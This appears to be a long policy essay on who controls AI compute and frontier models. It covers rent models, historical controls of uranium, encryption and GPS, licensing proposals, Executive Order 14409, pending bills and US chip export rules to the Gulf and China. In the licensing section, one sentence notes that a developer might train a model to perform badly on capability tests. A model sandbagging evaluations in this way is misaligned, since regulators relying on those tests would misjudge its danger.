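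In Song's model, the rent that chip owners earn can either nearly disappear or persist. If demand for AI output is fixed and better technology lets the same chips produce more, the chips eventually stop being scarce. In one simulation, their rent fell from 64.28 to almost zero. If total output is firmly limited and people still want more, owners keep earning rent, which rose from 445.50 to 606.53 in a simulation of that case. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in 2026 suggests that AI is currently closer to the second case, but one year of data isn't enough to tell whether this will last.

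Song also derives a formula for how much of the fixed good each person can use, once their use of the automated good has settled:

access share = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of the fixed asset.

In this formula δ, which is unrelated to Weitzman's δ, is the fraction of their remaining budget that people spend on the fixed good. Equalising one asset can make access less equal. Suppose there are two people and δ is one half. The first person has 70% of the purchasing power and 30% of the land, and the second has the reverse, so each has an access share of 50%. If a reform divides the land equally, the first person's share rises to 60% and the second's falls to 40%, because the inequality in land no longer offsets the inequality in purchasing power.

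If the first person has 70% of both, the same reform cuts their access share from 70% to 60%. Today's AI industry looks more like this second case, since the large cloud companies have big budgets and own most of the chips, so spreading chip ownership would probably reduce inequality of access. The perverse result is more likely for a poor region whose main asset is a site with cheap power for data centres, because losing part of that asset could leave the region with less access to AI.

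The same model applies to Tobin's choice between giving people cash and giving them goods. Cash leaves recipients at least as satisfied as free AI use that costs the same, because they can spend it on AI or something else. Providing AI directly is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of use. Points that people can't trade can equalise access to a public resource, but they also prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides.

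These results come from a model, and Song tests them only on simulated data. The model assumes competitive prices, a single fixed good, particular mathematical forms for people's preferences, and an automated good that uses up resources each time someone consumes it. Most importantly for AI, it includes the income from owning an asset but not the control that ownership gives. A company that can refuse to sell compute to a rival has power even if it earns no rent. Song also discloses extensive use of AI tools, including for the derivations, and says that people still had to complete a final check of the proofs. Readers who accept the formula for access shares can check the two-person example with simple arithmetic, but the broader claims need independent checking.

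### Uranium, encryption and satellite signals

The United States has tried to control access to powerful technologies before, with mixed results. Its strictest control covered fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel reactors or bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the owner of all such material in the country. From 1954 private companies could build reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel. Congress allowed private ownership in 1964 but kept the licences and inspections.

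Fissile material met all four conditions unusually well. Inspectors could weigh it, production required huge plants that the government owned, there were few legitimate buyers, and unlicensed transfers were a crime. The government also paid for production itself, so low private profits could not reduce supply. No private buyer, however rich, is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon. The change in 1964 shows that the state can give up ownership as long as it can still track the material and restrict its use. But the control let officials decide who received the material, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949.

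As with fissile material, only a few plants can make the most advanced AI chips. Unlike fissile material, AI chips have millions of ordinary uses and depend on private investment. To copy the 1946 arrangement, a government would have to replace spending approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide, or persuade investors to keep paying for chips they could not own.

Encryption was much harder to control. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could generally export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in about eight days using around 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators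 pursued him for about three years and then dropped the case. The government greatly relaxed the export rules in 2000.

The export rules forced companies that obeyed them to maintain separate products for foreign customers, while anyone with an internet connection could get PGP for free. Published model weights can also be copied, but the largest open-weight models don't run on an ordinary personal computer, as PGP did. As long as strong models need a lot of hardware, governments could try to limit their use by controlling that hardware, an option they didn't have with encryption.

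GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is closer to a hosted AI model because its operator can give different users different levels of service. The military degraded the civilian signal to limit its accuracy to about 100 metres, and reserved the precise signal for authorised receivers. Ordinary customers could not buy the military service or copy the satellites.

Users found a way around the restriction. A ground station that knows its exact position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. Companies sold these corrections to surveyors and other professionals, who could then recover much of the accuracy that the military had removed. The US Coast Guard broadcast corrections to ships for free. President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation in May 2000. A customer with a restricted AI model may likewise recover some of the missing capability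 by paying for more attempts or better tools, if the model can do the task at all.

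## Licensing developers and model releases

The US government could decide who received the precise GPS signal because it owned the satellites. Frontier models belong to private companies, so a government that wants a say in their release needs legal power over those companies, usually through licensing. Aircraft makers, drug companies and nuclear plant operators all need official permission before they can sell their products or run their plants. No federal statute requires American AI developers to get such permission, although in 2026 some began to act as if they needed it.

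### How a licence would work

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a developer must show that a model is safe before proceeding. A government could require approval at three points: before training, before the developer publishes the weights, and before it sells access to a model that it hosts. Refusing approval before training prevents the model from being built, but officials then have to judge a model that nobody can test yet. If hosted access turns out to be dangerous, the government can withdraw approval and the developer can switch the model off. Approval to publish weights is permanent in practice, because downloaded copies keep working.

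Mark and Scher take a different lesson from each of three American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design separately from its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug from laboratory research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate permits to build and run a reactor, as well as safety features that limit accidents. For AI, such features could include keeping a model off the internet and preventing anyone from copying it out of the developer's systems.

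A regulator must first decide which models require a licence. One option is to set a threshold for training compute. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. A developer knows the parameter and token counts before training starts, which makes compute a practical trigger for early approval. But a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $14 million in five years.

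Revenue is easier to check and exempts small companies, but it measures a developer's size rather than the danger of its model. Tests of what a model can do measure danger most directly, but they require a finished model, and a developer might train its model to do badly on the tests.

Once a model meets the trigger, the developer submits its evidence, and government staff or approved outside evaluators run their own tests. The regulator can approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a gradual launch or a duty to report accidents. The regulator needs a deadline, because an endless review has the same effect as a refusal. It also needs the power to suspend a model if problems appear later, and the developer needs to be able to appeal to a court.

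If a regulator refuses to license a release, customers can't use the model, whether they are rich or poor, but the developer's staff still can, including to build the next one. A licence that covers only releases could therefore concentrate capability further. To avoid this, the licence would have to cover internal use as well.

### Review under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which covers models based on their tested capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials and using classified tests, whether a model's cyber skills make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and to choose those partners together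 with the government. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order stops short of formal licensing and could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order provides for a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a workable mandatory system would need.

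The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Ten weeks later it was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders don't know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

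Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, citing mostly events in the weeks after the order (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it broadly in July once officials had agreed. Conner argues that a company that has just watched a rival lose its products will treat a government request as mandatory.

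This could be true even if officials rarely punish anyone. Suppose, as a rough example, that waiting 30 days would cost a developer $100 million in sales and having to withdraw a model would cost it $2 billion. The developer does better by waiting if it thinks refusing to wait carries more than a 5% risk of having to withdraw the model.

Commentators on the right reached the same view before Conner did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system in June as involuntary licensing, and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Both episodes are good evidence that the government could control releases in the summer of 2026, but they took place before the August framework existed, so they can't show how the government has applied it since.

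Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been justified, but he is more worried about how much discretion officials have. He gives two hypothetical examples of what an administration could do under secret rules. It could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but to require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the president.

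The order is almost entirely about cyber attacks, but one clause bears on unequal access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help critical organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations often can't afford what a large bank can. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear where the money would come from.

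### Bills, state laws and the White House Accord

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would explicitly let the federal government block unsafe models. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and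 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would make blocking a model much harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Such a law would apparently have prevented the department from acting against Anthropic as it did in June.

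Anthropic's bill would rely day to day on outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. That framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order restricting a model's development or internal use as well as its release. The secretary would first have to find that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Of these three proposals, the act is the only one reported to cover models that their developers have not released.

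California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, applies its strictest duties to developers that exceed the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind the law as having companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for state bodies to check. The report says California still has to settle which companies to cover as it puts the law into practice. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year.

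The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, is weaker than any of these. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the White House and the companies set the first deadlines, with auditors to be in place by 31 December and minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

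| Measure | Status | Power to stop a release | Provision on unequal access or ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, framework secret in October | None on paper | Help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September | Government, with appeal to a court | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | None reported |
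| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | None reported |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Rely on disclosure instead | California plans a public computing cluster |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | None |

These measures deal almost entirely with danger. Where they mention money, as in the $500 million thresholds, they use it to determine which companies have to comply. A company that passes the tests can then sell its model to whoever pays most and buy as many chips as it can afford.

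### Since the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so with 56 seats Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes and all Democrats agree, they would need 31 Republicans in the House with 259 seats, and 11 in the Senate with 56.

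The FRONTIER Act has moved furthest since the election. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, a Republican, has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The Senate draft would have overridden state laws more broadly, and Anthropic's proposal would override some of them. Companies prefer one national rule to many state ones, but a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws would leave the public with less protection.

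Other members of Congress want to go beyond licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. A pause would stop rich developers from building more powerful models, but it would leave today's leading developers with the best ones. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for a bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

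Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act addresses wealth more directly, although it isn't a licensing scheme. It would let verified agents use major online platforms on behalf of consumers. This could help people with cheap agents, because platforms could no longer admit only their own agents and those of favoured partners. It wouldn't change the quality of the agents or how many someone can afford.

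By early December, lawmakers had no clear consensus on which of these ideas to pass or whether to override state laws, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump continues to resist rules that might slow the industry. Cruz has said he hopes the two parties can agree on catastrophic risk, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports. If they do, the law will probably address that risk but not wealth.

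### Who can afford to comply

Licensing may even help the richest companies. If complying cost every developer $10 million a year in tests, staff and lawyers, that would be 20% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. The small company would have to raise its prices, leave the market or sell itself to a larger one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would serve as a "moat" against competition, according to Baker Botts.

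The $10 million price is an invented figure. It would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on building a frontier model. The need for chips, power and researchers keeps far more companies out of that market than a licence at this price would. The burden would be much heavier for a small company that adapts an existing model, if the law covered such companies.

Waiting for a license could cost developers more than the paperwork does. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were about four months behind the closed ones, so a 30-day review could use up a quarter of such a lead. A large company can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one product has nothing to sell. If the start-up's annual costs are $50 million, it spends about $4 million in those 30 days.

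Companies also need to know the rules. In August the White House showed its framework to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. A company that has read the framework can prepare for review while it trains its model. Publishing the framework would remove this advantage with almost no downside, except for any details that would help someone cheat on the tests.

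Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold exempts small companies. Under Anthropic's framework, the company with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing unless it spent more than $1 billion on research. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would pay 2% of it. The FDA offers another model. It can waive its application fee, which is more than $4 million for a new drug, for a small company's first application.

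Critics can answer that a successful company eventually reaches the threshold. If it makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it has to sell another $100 million a year to recover the $10 million. It may decide to stay below the threshold, or sell itself to a company that already complies, which would increase concentration. The law could reduce this problem by phasing in the cost. If companies paid 2% of their revenue above $500 million, up to $10 million, one with $600 million would pay $2 million and only those with $1 billion or more would pay the full $10 million. The government would have to cover the rest, because a safety test has to be done in full.

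This problem is most serious for companies that grow slowly. A company growing as fast as Anthropic did in early 2026 would go from $50 million to over $500 million in six months, and a 2% cost would be unlikely to stop it. On the evidence so far, a well-designed threshold therefore addresses most of the entry-barrier argument at the frontier.

However, the threshold would also exempt a small developer that built a dangerous model. If the developer published the weights before its revenue reached $500 million, the licensing requirement would apply too late to prevent the release. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but would also bring back the burden on small companies.

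### Conditions that would address concentration

A government could use licences against concentration if it attached different conditions to them. From 1994 to 2003, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission capped how much mobile spectrum one company could hold in one area, so that the richest bidder could not buy all of it.

A similar cap for AI could limit the share of compute that one company may own. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A cap of 20% would have forced it to sell chips or stop buying them until others caught up. OpenAI, which was using about 11% of the total but owned very little, would have been unaffected. A cap on use would therefore restrict different companies than a cap on ownership. Either cap would need a register of chips, which doesn't exist, and could reduce the total supply if nobody else was willing to build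 the data centres.

A duty to supply would require a licensed developer to serve any eligible customer on published terms. This would stop the developer from cutting off a rival or reserving its best model for one favoured partner. The duty would do little for customers who can't pay the published price. The developer would also need permission to refuse dangerous customers, and might use that exception against competitors.

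A licence condition that reserved computing capacity for poorer users would address unequal wealth more directly. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, roughly half of them to serve customers. If its licence had required it to set aside 5% of that half for schools, clinics and small firms, they would have had about 43,500 H100-equivalents. At a rental price of $3 an hour each, that capacity would be worth about $1.1 billion a year. OpenAI would have to recover the money from other customers or its investors, and officials would have to choose who qualified for the free capacity.

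A licence could also require approval whenever a developer's ownership changes. Under such a rule, regulators could have reviewed the deals that combined X, xAI and SpaceX, even though the three companies were in different markets. Competition authorities review mergers mainly for their effect on competition, but a licensing agency could also consider how much power one owner would gain.

All these conditions work only if the developer wants the licence enough to accept them. If the licence covers only releases, a company that finds the terms too burdensome can keep its model for internal use.

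### Legal obstacles

American developers could challenge a licence as a restriction on free speech. The main precedent is a case from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that a machine runs and people can't easily read. The case never reached the Supreme Court and isn't binding precedent.

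Mark and Scher expect courts to treat training algorithms as protected speech, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They think model weights are closer to object code, since nobody communicates ideas by exchanging trillions of numbers. Developers could reply that a model's function is to produce language, so the law can't separate what it does from what it expresses. Users might also claim a right to receive the output, since the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers.

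Even if courts treat a release as speech, a licence could survive with the right procedure. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly and go to court itself to justify a ban. The judge's role in Anthropic's draft bill would fit this rule well, but a secret framework with no published standards or appeal would not.

A licence meant to limit the influence of wealth would be harder to defend in court than one meant to prevent danger. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the government may not restrict some people's speech to increase the relative influence of others. In *Citizens United* (2010) it protected political spending by corporations, and Mark and Scher expect opponents of regulation to argue that using AI to spread a message is similar to such spending. A law that limited how many AI agents a billionaire could use in an election campaign would probably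 be struck down on these grounds. Limits on owning chips would be easier to defend because they have less to do with speech.

A mandatory system also needs a statute. Under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear permission from Congress before they decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher consider slow rulemaking the largest obstacle to approval regulation, because models may change faster than an agency can finish a rule. A duty to supply below cost could also lead to a claim that the government had taken private property without paying for it.

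Some states have passed or considered laws that limit their own power to restrict computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, the first of these, requires any state restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A cap on one company's share of chips would be difficult to justify under that test, because the state would have to show that a milder measure would not work. Montana's law can't block a federal licensing requirement, since valid federal law overrides state law. But the right it protects is most valuable to those who can afford a data centre, and if Congress does nothing, the law makes it harder for the state to limit how much computing power a rich company owns.

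## Export rules on chips

The US government has no general power to license AI models, but since October 2022 it has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chips are the easiest part of the supply chain to control because officials can count them at the factory. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology or software can also need an American licence, so TSMC can't avoid the controls by shipping from Taiwan.

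### Threshold, destination and licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, and who will own or use it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security measures power as total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

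1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A buyer could get around it by linking many weaker chips, so the controls also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre.

The rules depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same restrictions as its parent. Officials review each license application under a policy chosen in advance. They refuse almost all applications under a presumption of denial, grant almost all under a presumption of approval, and have the most discretion under case-by-case review.

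The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China versions with slower connections. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the connection speed criterion with performance density and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 was just under a lower threshold of 2,400. Because the thresholds are public, chipmakers can design export chips to fall just below them.

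In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, then reversed course in July.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have limited how much compute most of the world could buy. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's location, size and security.

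The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, were in the top group. Companies from these countries could keep buying chips without a licence for use within the group, once they had certified that they would follow the rules. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the bottom group as Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The United States would still refuse export licences for these places by default. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, was in the middle group.

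The table shows the limits for the middle group. The bureau set most of them in TPP, and the last column converts them into H100s.

| Buyer | Limit | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone placing small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| All larger buyers in one country without special status | 790 million TPP in total, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government signs an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
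| One company with "national" validated status, in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| One company from the top group with "universal" validated status | 7% of its own compute in any one country, 25% in the whole middle group | Depends on the company |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards a country's cap. At $30,000 a chip, an order that size cost about $51 million, more than almost any university spends on AI hardware. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were smaller than this. The caps therefore affected only buyers with a lot of money.

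Companies could get validated status if they accepted strict security conditions and passed a review by several government departments. The bureau set the national limits to keep these companies about 12 months behind the computing clusters it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

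Suppose a Brazilian company has $3 billion, enough for 100,000 H100s. Without validated status, it could buy at most 50,000, and only if no other large buyer in Brazil had already used part of the cap. If officials approved its security and granted that status, it could own 320,000 by 2027, and its budget would again be the limit. So the rule weakened the link between wealth and the ability to build models, but only for companies without validated status. It also had no way to divide a country's allocation among buyers. The bureau reviewed purchase orders, so one rich company that ordered early could have taken all of it.

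The richest American companies faced much looser limits. With universal status, Google could have placed 7% of its roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in Brazil, or about 280,000. That is more than five times the basic cap for the whole country. The rule did not limit how many chips Google could own in the United States.

The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training it took 10²⁶ operations or more. The bureau reasoned that a thief could copy stolen weights and instantly send them anywhere. The rule exempted open-weight models and put no new restriction on customers who used a hosted model over the internet. A wealthy company in the middle group could therefore buy as much use of an American model as it could afford, even though it couldn't buy enough chips to build a rival.

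### Rescission and an eighteen-month gap

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the requirements would burden American companies and stifle innovation, and that dozens of friendly countries resented their second-tier status. The bureau promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

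Policy then moved towards selling more. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which set a goal of having other countries adopt American AI technology and standards. The Tom's Hardware article *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that in 2026 the department denied it was bringing back the Diffusion rule and said it would formalise a new approach.

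The US government formally rescinded the earlier rule only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on renting chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares the long gap to throwing out a working toaster before buying another.

### How the Gulf states bought their way in

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in the Diffusion rule's middle group, with a basic cap of 50,000 H100s each. Since October 2023, they had also been among the 43 countries whose buyers needed a licence. Both governments had plenty of money for chips, so their constraint was getting permission to buy them.

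In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later, in the same week that Washington dropped the Diffusion rule, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus there. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The annual limit would be ten times what the old cap had allowed over three years.

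The first large licences for Gulf companies were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. If each GB300 is counted as only one B300 processor, which the National Law Review puts at 54,000 TPP, each company's allowance was 1.89 billion TPP, equivalent to about 119,000 H100s. Each company could therefore buy more than the Diffusion rule would have allowed all unvalidated buyers in its country combined, even if that country had a government agreement.

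Officials decided who got the chips in these deals, but the buyers had wealth to bargain with. A poorer country can promise to keep chips secure, but not to invest $1.4 trillion. Security commitments were still a real part of the agreements, and American companies keep control of most of the planned Emirati capacity, so the deals were less like simple purchases. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees for small and middle powers. These would help countries that can't afford their own chips, but a country with little to offer in return will probably get a weaker guarantee.

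### Current terms for China

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, then one generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200 (TPP 15,832) and AMD's MI325X (20,919) qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200 (about 36,000) does not.

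The exporter has to certify, among other things, that

- the sale won't delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans;
- total exports of that chip to China, measured in TPP, won't exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer isn't a military user and will check who rents its computing power;
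- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment.

The 50% condition limits Chinese customers to half as many H200s as American customers have received, but sets no fixed cap on the total. If American customers have received 2 million H200s, Chinese customers can have 1 million. If American customers receive another million, the Chinese limit rises by 500,000.

Trump also tied approval to a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If each chip sold for $30,000, a 25% fee on all of them would bring in about $6.6 billion. The fee gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, whatever it thinks of the security risk.

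But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the less powerful H20 in 2025, so American restrictions may not have been the only obstacle. If the approved chips had arrived, they could have nearly doubled the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

### Measures in the year-end defence bill

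Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. On 3 December 2026, the last committee leader whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

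The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the version that lawmakers circulated in November as permanent. The act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips. The original version would have let Congress review and block chip exports, as it can with major arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post that attacked the bill for limiting Trump's authority, but the White House later helped write the provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

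The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a tracking or inventory system that could reveal whether they had gone to China. An industry group that includes Nvidia called such tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. Nvidia has since said it will require certain cloud customers outside the United States to install its own location software, which makes the objection harder to sustain. Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls directly on those countries' companies. ASML, a Dutch equipment maker, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

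Unlike the other three measures, the GAIN AI Act was mainly meant to give American buyers priority. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes (Mondaq, *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation*, 2025). The Senate passed it in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign. The bureau's January 2026 rule gives American buyers a similar priority for the chips it covers, though the bureau can change that rule much more easily than Congress could change a statute.

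### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 number at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 each, that many chips would be worth $4.2 billion.

Prosecutors have found only a small part of this smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,300 chips at the same price. Prosecutors said that members of the network bought chips through intermediaries, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and misdescribed the goods on shipping papers. Smugglers also use companies in third countries that order servers for a plausible data centre and then send them on.

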